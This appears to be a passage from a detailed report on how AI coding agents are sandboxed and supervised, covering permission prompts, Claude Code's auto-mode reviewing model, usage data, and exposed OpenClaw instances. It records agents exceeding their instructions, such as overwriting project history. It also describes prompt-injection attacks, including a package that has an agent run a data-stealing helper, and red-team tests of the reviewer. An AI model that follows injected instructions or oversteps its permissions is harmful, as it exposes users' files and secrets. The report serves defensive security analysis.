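The virtual machine can access only two folders on the user's computer, the one the user selects and one containing Claude settings. Passwords and keys stay in the computer's own credential store. A misbehaving agent can still ruin everything in the selected folder, although Cowork can share folders as read-only or without permission to delete.

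At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model and passes on its commands, and no program outside could exempt a command from the isolation. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can cause that process to let a command run unsandboxed.

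Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside. Under the old design, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Now the agent can still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and servers the agent's code can reach. That is plausible for the code itself, but users now depend more on Anthropic's host software to send every command to the right place.

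Moving the local add-on programs, called MCP servers, out of the virtual machine and onto the host was a bigger concession. Some of them, such as those that work with a local database, had to run on the host anyway. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine updated. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. A hijacked agent could misuse whatever access such a program has to the host.

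Anthropic loosened its design because startup was unreliable and some software didn't work inside the isolated environment. The same problems drive users to switch a sandbox off. Anthropic made its compromise for all users and kept the agent's code isolated, whereas an individual Claude Code user who has these problems can turn off the whole sandbox.

### The case for leaving isolation to the user

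Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary" (quoted by Barbaste and colleagues). A user who sees the word "sandbox" may assume that it contains the agent, give the agent riskier work, and never set up the container or virtual machine that would contain it. A user who reads that Pi has no sandbox at least knows that Pi does not isolate itself.

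Claude Code's documentation shows how easily this misunderstanding could arise. A user can tell the sandbox to block reads of a password file, but the agent's file-reading tool can still open it. The sandbox's list of allowed websites doesn't limit the agent's web-fetching tool either. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide, from May 2026, mentions a warning in this case, which users may miss. The setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start instead is also opt-in.

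These are good reasons to describe a sandbox precisely, enclose more of the agent and stop when the protection fails. They are weaker reasons to ship no sandbox at all, because leaving it out helps only if users then set up something better. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, asked 68 people who use coding agents whether they ran them in a sandbox:

| Use of a sandbox | People | Share |
| :- | -: | -: |
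| Use one now | 26 | 38% |
| Used one in the past | 7 | 10% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51% |

Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one and 26% thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, so false confidence in a weak sandbox wasn't the main obstacle for this group.

The survey is small and informal. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and courses at Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security, so the true rate of sandbox use is probably lower than the survey found. But the survey may also undercount isolation, because 26 respondents used Codex and may not have known that its sandbox was on. At most two respondents used Pi, whose users may be more willing than most to set up their own protection. They can do so with extensions that add Anthropic's sandbox or a small virtual machine.

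### Broken tools and fewer prompts

Sandboxes also get in the way of ordinary work. Docker doesn't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, which tracks file changes. Plain `ssh`, which logs in to other computers, and most database software can't connect even to servers the user has allowed, because they bypass the proxy. The blogger DeepakNess tried a sandbox in Antigravity, another Google coding product, where it was off by default. It repeatedly prompted for a command that changed the ownership of some files, and DeepakNess turned the sandbox off again.

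Among the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight had trouble with network connections, eight with having to set up their tools again, and seven with sharing files. Even so, 26 (79%) were still using a sandbox, and nine of those reported no significant difficulties.

A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, because the agent doesn't have to ask before running commands that stay within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts give users a reason besides security to turn the sandbox on.

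The figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the sandbox and doesn't explain whom it compared. People who chose to try the sandbox may also have had work that suited it. More importantly, the baseline is from a time when users approved commands themselves. Under auto mode, the second model already handles most of those approvals, so the sandbox saves a new user much less effort. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a shift from approving individual actions to setting boundaries in advance, but a year later the sandbox was still optional and automated approval had become the default.

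Narrow exceptions can solve many of the compatibility problems. If a command fails, Gemini CLI can ask for a specific folder or network access for that one run. Claude Code lets users add a folder or server, or exclude a command from the sandbox. The May version of Anthropic's guide suggested excluding every Docker command, but the newer version warns that such a broad exclusion covers everything the tool can do, which for Docker can mean control of the whole computer.

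### Platforms, cost and expertise

Developers of coding agents also have to provide a different sandbox for each operating system. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so Anthropic tells Windows users to choose a Linux environment inside Windows, a container or a virtual machine. On Linux, it needs much the same extra setup as Codex's. Gemini CLI has a Windows sandbox, but it changes the security labels on files, and those changes remain after the session ends.

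Codex and Gemini CLI both support all three systems, so the problem is solvable. Nanobot's developers shipped no isolation for the sake of consistency, which also leaves users unprotected when their computers could easily provide it. Claude Code's sandbox works on a Mac with nothing extra to install. Its makers could turn it on by default there and leave it optional on Windows, though the same program would then behave differently on different machines.

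Codex's sandbox may not start inside a container, because the container can block the operations that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI tells these users to turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on the container for isolation. Some people running Codex with "full access" are therefore well isolated, and a count of who has disabled the sandbox would overstate how many are at risk.

Building a sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code, and Barbaste and colleagues count it among the features they studied that take the most work to build. But limited resources don't fully explain why some agents lack one. Hermes and OpenCode each contain more than half a million lines of code and have no operating-system sandbox of their own. Hermes's developers put their effort into scanning files and add-ons for injected instructions, and they let users run commands in containers or on remote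 machines. OpenCode's developers wrote a system that analyses the structure of each command to determine whether to ask the user for permission.

Smaller projects can reuse isolation tools that others have built. Anthropic published the code of its sandbox, and one of Pi's extensions uses it. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent with a core of about 100 lines, can run its commands in Docker or bubblewrap. The developers still have to support users whose tools break, which may take more work over time than the initial programming. If they leave isolation out, others may end up adding it. Databricks, a data company, built Omnigent, which runs other makers' agents, including Pi and OpenCode, in a sandbox.

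Expert users may have good reasons to turn off a built-in sandbox, such as already working in a virtual machine, and Codex lets them do so with one option. But even experts may not be safe without any isolation. Few users are more expert than OpenAI's own staff, yet OpenAI describes a configuration for its own use that permits only Codex's read-only and project-folder sandboxes, so employees can't select full access. The configuration also makes their usual development folder writable from the start, which removes one common reason to turn the sandbox off.

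### Sandboxes that are easier to use

Prasakis used the survey to design SideKernel, a sandbox for Claude Code on a Mac. It runs the agent in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Typing `sclaude` in a project folder starts a Claude Code session with access to that folder. SideKernel copies in the user's Claude settings, so there is little to set up again. It also makes web servers running inside the sandbox available on the Mac automatically. A program outside the virtual machine adds the user's Claude credentials to requests, so the agent doesn't have to hold them.

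This convenience weakens the isolation in some ways. The agent can destroy anything in the shared folder and open network ports on the Mac. Outgoing traffic is also unrestricted until the user turns on a switch that blocks connections to everything except Anthropic's servers.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with similar products on 23 tests of features that survey respondents had found lacking or awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product, each passed 19, while three others each passed 12. SideKernel's developer wrote the tests, so its high score is unsurprising. The tests check only whether a feature exists, although Prasakis added notes on how awkward each one was to use.

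Letting a sandboxed agent build and run containers is one of the harder compatibility problems. Docker Sandboxes handles it by giving each agent a microVM with its own private copy of Docker and no access to the host's copy. It starts agents in bypass mode by default because Docker considers prompts unnecessary when the virtual machine provides the protection. The virtual machine protects the host, but a hijacked agent can still damage files and misuse network access and secrets that the user has given it.

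Neither product has yet been shown to change users' behaviour. A usable sandbox that people have to find and install may raise the share who keep it on, but it can't help the 60% of non-users in Prasakis's survey who had never considered one. Agent developers could reach those people by building in such a sandbox and turning it on for new users.

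## How developers run Claude Code

Prasakis could ask only 68 people how they run their agents, but Anthropic can observe far more through usage data on how people answer Claude Code's permission prompts and which settings they choose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports some of these figures and an experiment on how well people spot dangerous commands. Most of the data come from the months before August 2026, while Claude Code still started in Manual mode.

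### What the usage data show

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
| :- | -: |
| Permission prompts that users approved, reported in March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved, reported in August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had created an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
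| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Between the two reports, the share of permission prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have made fewer bad requests. Allow rules should have raised that share, since they let routine commands run without a prompt, and a larger share of the remaining prompts might be worth rejecting.

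The figure for plans, which Claude writes in ordinary language before starting work, suggests that users do push back when they read what they are asked to approve. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% is not a precise measure of inattention.

Some allow rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% let an interpreter such as Python or Node.js run any script, which gives Claude Code nearly the same access. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had given Claude Code free use of the shell. If they are shares of users with a rule, who made up 49.5% of active users, then about a quarter of all active users had done so (0.48 × 49.5% = 24%). The share of users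 with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The 25% for bypass mode is a share of sessions, and the share of users could be much smaller. Suppose 10% of users always work in bypass mode and start three times as many sessions as everyone else (invented figures). Then their share of sessions is

(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

The 62%, by contrast, includes anyone who had ever taken either step, even with a single click.

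People also let the agent do more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often, according to Anthropic, but they interrupt the agent more. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. That works only if they notice it in time, which gets harder when the agent's commands are more complicated or several agents run at once.

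### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how many harmful requests people approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

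Anthropic also tested auto mode, its AI reviewer, on the same commands. The testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
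| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than someone who had been clicking through prompts all session.

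Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The habituation studies would predict this pattern. Part of the drop could also reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no files or passwords of their own to lose. Participants in the browser experiments also overrode more warnings when they felt safe in a laboratory. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the experiment gives an average for the group but can't show whether some people are reliably good at catching such commands. Anthropic was also evaluating a product it sells. Even if people at work caught three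 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

Yan (2026) reports a very different result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules in advance.

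The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan's estimated differences between the groups imply that people approving each action blocked about 60% and the automated reviewer 54%. The groups were too small for the six-point difference to be reliable, but people clearly didn't do far worse than the model, although they had in Anthropic's experiment.

The participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Someone using Claude Code in Manual mode may see hundreds of technical prompts, almost none of which matter. Human review may therefore work reasonably well when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing.

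Developers' accounts suggest that their attention also varies with the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how pressed for time they were and what the action could do. A catch rate from one test setting may therefore hide a large difference between, say, a hurried bug fix and a change to a live database.

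### Settings files on GitHub

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. Each file lists the commands that a developer lets Claude Code run in that project without asking.

| What the rule allows without a prompt | Share of files |
| :- | -: |
| `find` with any options, which can search for files and run other commands on them | 29.0% |
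| `rm` with any options, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` with any options, which downloads and uploads data | 21.3% |
| `git push`, which sends code to a shared server | 19.7% |
| Any Python script | 14.5% |
| Any Node.js script | 14.4% |

Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rule, which blocks a command outright.

These percentages don't represent all users. Developers normally keep this file out of shared code, so those who published it may be less experienced or less careful than average. People who have never saved a rule may not have the file, which would make broad rules look more common than they are. UpGuard also treats each file as a separate user, though one developer can have many projects. Its count probably understates how many people use deny rules, because users and organisations can also put rules in other settings files. Anthropic's own data, which don't have these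 problems, confirm that broad allow rules are common.

Claude Code's design also helps explain why allow rules far outnumber deny rules. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule with one click, and the suggested rule can cover every use of a command. A user who wants a deny rule has to think of the danger in advance and add the rule to the settings.

Developers often write restrictions for the agent in a place where nothing enforces them. CLAUDE.md is a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Claude Code has a matching built-in control for only about 4–16% of these rules, depending on how close the match must be. A deny rule can enforce "never run `npm publish`", but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets",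 because that requires inspecting the contents of each change. Developers who write either rule get no indication of whether anything will enforce it.

Deny rules are limited because they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule against `curl` does not reliably block network access and recommends the sandbox's network limits instead.

### How many sessions were isolated

None of these figures shows whether Claude Code was running in isolation. A rule that allows every deletion puts little at risk if the agent runs in a container with only a copy of the project. Bypass mode may sometimes be a sign of isolation, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for "Isolated containers and VMs only".

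Some people follow that advice. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) described three projects completed in bypass mode within 48 hours. One ran in a Docker container, and the other two started in Claude Code's web version, which runs on Anthropic's servers, though one of these later moved to a laptop. The talk was for Claude Code enthusiasts, who cheered the advice to always use bypass mode but not the advice never to use it.

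Two comments on *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a forum post from January 2026, show how misleading the usage data can be. One person runs Claude Code in bypass mode inside an isolated container they built. Another finds 100 requests an hour impossible to check and approves them by hand without looking closely. In Anthropic's data, the first person's sessions would be among the 25% in bypass mode and the second person's clicks would count as human review, although the first person is probably much better protected.

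Anthropic has not published the share of users who turn on Claude Code's sandbox or run the whole program in a container or virtual machine. It could presumably count sandboxed sessions as easily as sessions in bypass mode, but containers that users built themselves would be harder to detect. The closest substitute is Prasakis's survey, in which 38% of respondents used a sandbox with some coding agent. If that rate applied to the 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, 15.5% of interactive sessions would have had neither prompts nor isolation (25% × 0.62). If 90% of bypass sessions were isolated, the figure would be 2.5%. Both figures are consistent with the available evidence.

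*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what the script does. The reports don't show how often agents mishandle files, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Some of these users may also have isolated the agent, since an agent in a container can still ruin a project folder that the user shared with it.

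### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle ground between asking the user to approve every action and never asking. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a second model for review.

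The second model makes a quick initial decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. Claude receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and a prompt injection in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also lacks useful context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. A separate check scans incoming material for prompt injections and warns the agent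 about anything suspicious.

In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, the Taiwanese developer timwei (2026) gives an everyday example. Claude couldn't upload an article to GitHub and suspected that the computer was using the wrong account. It tried to look through the saved login details, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Claude then gave timwei two commands to run by hand, and the upload worked. The incident made timwei realise that they couldn't explain what auto mode blocked, even though they used it every day.

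On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to timwei, an update on 25 September extended this to every plan. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that sessions started by a script, or through Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, still begin in Manual mode.

The change also overrides some of users' existing settings. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules that it recognises as broad enough to run any code, such as a rule for every Python script. This goes further than Elasticsearch's change, which left upgraded installations with their old settings. Anthropic acknowledges that the list of ignored rules is incomplete, and narrower rules still apply.

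Users who chose bypass mode as their default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. They have the most to gain from auto mode, because nothing else reviews their agent's actions. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. The published figure of 25% predates the new default, so it can't show how many others have switched.

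### How often auto mode is wrong

When it launched auto mode, Anthropic reported error rates from three tests:

| What the reviewing model judged | Number | Error |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

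The 17% figure is the most relevant and the least precise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the model might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, though its later experiment suggests that few people do.

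The 0.4% false alarm rate is low enough for ordinary work. An agent that takes 500 actions would be wrongly blocked about twice, and it can usually find another way to continue. However, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), 10,000 actions would lead to about eight correct blocks and 40 wrong ones. A user who checked the blocks would mostly find false alarms and might learn to dismiss them.

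Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode and published more evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after the improvements. Some of these attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never seen, so the gain didn't come only from fixing known examples.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the comparison doesn't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. If auto-mode sessions were flagged three times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode despite the lower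 percentage.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection attacks. It tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, the test provides very little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

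Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, but a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the same test. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% in its full-access mode, so a reviewer can prevent many attacks when the underlying model is more vulnerable.

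In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Willison described an attack that a reviewing model might struggle to stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals whatever data it can reach. The command looks like ordinary setup, and the harmful code is inside a program that the reviewer hasn't read.

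### A better judge without a boundary

The new default does not remove any isolation users had before. Manual mode asks before Claude's file tools work outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can. Claude Code now relies by default on a model's judgement instead of a person's. In the experiment, that change cut the number of dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116.

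The almost eightfold reduction is large, but the way people use auto mode may offset some of it. Anthropic promotes the mode for long, uninterrupted tasks, and an agent that runs longer has more chances to do something dangerous. If the agent attempted eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many would get through as before. Nothing suggests that use has grown that much, but the experiment measured only the risk of each dangerous command, rather than the total over a day's work.

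Auto mode also doesn't limit the damage from its mistakes. In Willison's example, a sandbox with no access to private files would protect them even if both the agent and the reviewer treated the package as safe.

A model's mistakes are also more likely to repeat across users. A hundred developers might react differently to the same suspicious prompt, but an attack that reliably fools the reviewing model could work on everyone who uses the default. But Anthropic can correct such a weakness for everyone at once, as it tried to do after Apollo's tests, while an update can't make users more attentive.

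Users have limited control over how the reviewer decides. Michael and Roesner argue that any permission system for agents must be open about when and how it uses a model to make decisions. Claude Code partly meets this requirement by letting users print the default rules and change what the reviewer trusts, blocks or allows. But the reviewer still interprets those rules, and someone who accepts the default may, like timwei, never look at them.

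Anthropic could have turned on the sandbox by default instead of auto mode, or alongside it. It describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and some tools need access that the sandbox blocks. Auto mode is much easier to give to everyone because it needs no setup. The two can work together: the model screens actions, and the sandbox limits the damage from any that the model wrongly allows.

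For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. This is sensible if reviews are rare and careful, but it would offer little protection to someone who had already approved 50 prompts that afternoon.

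## OpenClaw on the public internet

Claude Code now starts with a second model checking what the agent does. By contrast, OpenClaw, a free personal assistant, runs commands on its owner's machine without permission prompts or a sandbox unless the owner changes the settings. Tens of thousands of owners also made OpenClaw reachable from the public internet, where researchers could count the installations.

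The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates its public launch to November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. Owners give it instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat app. According to Fortune (2026), it can manage calendars, read files, browse and shop online, and write emails.

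OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that holds the owner's settings and the passwords for connected services. The gateway also provides a control panel, a web page for directing the agent. A stranger who gets into the control panel can use whatever the owner has connected, such as a mailbox or a company's source code.

*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, quotes Steinberger as saying that the project drew two million visitors in one week. Steinberger also warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installer displays a security warning. Cruz believes most users click through the warning, but Bitsight didn't measure this. Online influencers recommended running OpenClaw on a rented server, sometimes while telling viewers it had no guardrails.

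### Counting the exposed copies

On 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet, according to MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Larger counts soon followed. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* covers the end of January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a study by SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* gives SecurityScorecard's later total. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, by the blog CyberDesserts (2026), gives a figure for 31 March from a search of Censys data.

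| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | What the number covers | Reported by |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| 25 January | Hundreds | Control panels that one researcher found | MITRE |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with the control panel's title | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances, added up over daily scans of one port | Cruz |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's first total, on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
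| By 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's later total | Constantinescu |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that answered a scan on one of four ports | CyberDesserts |
| Undated | 250,586 | Entries on the Watchboard | AI Insight Log |

These figures partly measure different things. SecurityScorecard's first total averages 1.4 instances per address. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which checked the company's claims against OpenClaw's code, reports that the scan recognised control panels by their icons and also searched security certificates and domain names. One server can have several domain names, so the total may include some instances twice. Bitsight's figure accumulates over 13 days, so a server that ran for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout. Censys searched only for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would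 have missed instances that already had the OpenClaw name.

SecurityScorecard's count also rose during its research. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard's first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances. Some of the increase to 40,214 may have come from the additional search methods. The jump to 135,000 seems more likely to reflect a change in what SecurityScorecard counted than new installations. Constantinescu describes the jump as happening on the same day as earlier counts, so it would have required about 95,000 new exposed copies within a day, three times as many as Bitsight found in almost two weeks. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* nevertheless attributes the growth to adoption.

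The largest totals for OpenClaw instances on the public internet are the least informative. Penligent relays a report that the count on SecurityScorecard's dashboard passed 220,000. The Watchboard, a list of instances, has about 335,000 records according to ClawHub's *Exposure Sentinel*, a tool for searching it, and 605,904 according to fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. The list notes whether each instance is active and requires a login, which suggests that the total includes instances that have gone offline or that strangers can't enter. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites more than 500,000 internet-facing instances but only about 15,000 that attackers could exploit through known flaws that let them run commands.

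An exposed control panel may still be protected. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach required a token, a secret that works like a password. That protection was sometimes weak. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

Estimates of how many instances had exploitable flaws are inconsistent. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as having flaws that let attackers run their own commands, which is 32% of 40,214. Press reports of the same study also say that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, but 12,812 is only 45% of even the smaller number of addresses. SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%, which matches a revised count, relayed by Penligent, of 15,200 vulnerable addresses out of 42,900.

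None of these counts can be converted into a share of users. According to the analysis of SecurityScorecard's claims, OpenClaw's code doesn't report installations to its developers, so even they can't know how many people run it. The number of agents on Moltbook, which a researcher quoted by Fortune in February put at 770,000, can't be used instead, because one installation could register many agents and many owners never joined.

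The scans show how slowly people update. On 9 February, 39.5% of the exposed control panels still had the Clawdbot name and 38.5% the Moltbot name. The project had used the Moltbot name for only about three days, so the owners of those panels had either installed the program then and not updated it since, or installed an outdated copy later, which Bitsight saw happening. Versions before the OpenClaw release let owners configure the gateway without a password.

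### Whether the network default was to blame

SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on a bad default. Techzine and SiliconANGLE (2026) relay its claim that OpenClaw listens on every network address by default, while Censys wrote that it listens only on the local machine. Each description is accurate for one way of installing OpenClaw.

OpenClaw listens only locally by default when installed directly on a computer. The analysis of SecurityScorecard's claims quotes the line of code that sets this default in a version released in early February. If the owner has chosen no setting, the program uses "loopback", the local address. That version will not start on any other address without a password or token. In Docker, the supplied configuration makes OpenClaw listen on every address. The project's current documentation confirms both defaults. OpenClaw's *Security* describes the container setting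 as a deliberate exception, saying that container images "default to an exposed bind".

The analysis favors the project on most points, and it covers a newer version than most owners of exposed instances were running. But Censys described the same local default in January, so the default probably predates the scans.

The Docker setting has the same cause as the unprotected Redis image. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*, the setup script chooses the wider setting because the owner's browser couldn't reach a gateway that listened only inside its own container. As with the database images, strangers can connect only if outside traffic can reach the container through the host. It usually can't on a laptop behind a home router, but it often can on a rented server.

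An owner who sets up a firewall can still leave OpenClaw exposed. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that traffic to a Docker container takes a different route through Linux than ordinary traffic, so it can bypass rules that apply only to the host. The owner has to add rules for it to a separate list. Running OpenClaw in a container, as security advice recommends, therefore improves isolation but makes the network setup riskier.

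Owners who installed OpenClaw directly had to expose it to the internet themselves, and Cruz describes how. During setup, the owner chooses where the gateway listens. Despite its name, the "LAN" (local area network) option covers every address, including a rented server's public one. An owner who picks it and then visits the control panel from home gets an error because the connection isn't encrypted. Turning on `allowInsecureAuth`, a setting mentioned in the error message, removes the obstacle. OpenClaw then requires a token, but the owner can choose a trivial one.

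Other owners left the gateway listening locally but put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside connections and passes them on. The gateway then treated every connection as local, which could leave the control panel completely open even though the network setting still showed the safe option.

Users can also get weaker settings from guides. E2B rents out sandboxes for agents, and its *Quick start* has users turn on two of OpenClaw's insecure options. The guide's sample code falls back to a token printed in the guide. The agent runs in E2B's sandbox, so the user's computer is not at risk, but the sample code puts the user's OpenAI key in that sandbox.

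SecurityScorecard was therefore right about Docker but wrong about direct installation. The published scans don't separate the two, so it is unknown how many of the exposed copies came from each. According to the analysis, however, 45% of the copies that SecurityScorecard found were on Alibaba's cloud and 24.5% were on DigitalOcean's. People who rent a server for an assistant usually want to reach it from elsewhere. antirez predicted that Redis users who wanted remote access would undo a local-only default, and many OpenClaw users did something similar.

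### The sandbox and what the project expects

OpenClaw has had an optional sandbox since at least 10 January 2026, when Clawdbot's documentation said that tools run on the host if the sandbox is off. OpenClaw's documentation from June still called the sandbox optional. The current guide, *The trust boundary*, says, "Sandboxing is off by default," and that commands run on the gateway's machine without prompts.

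Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw required human approval for commands in early February. The analysis of SecurityScorecard's claims lists approval as a default protection, but MITRE, writing the same week, found that destructive operations needed no approval. The current documentation matches MITRE's finding.

The sandbox is strict once an owner turns it on. The standard version runs the agent's tools in a container with no network access, no special root privileges and a read-only system. If an owner tells OpenClaw to run a command in the sandbox but none is available, the command fails. In the same situation, Claude Code runs the command without one by default. But OpenClaw's gateway and its stored passwords stay outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can't protect them from someone who takes over the gateway.

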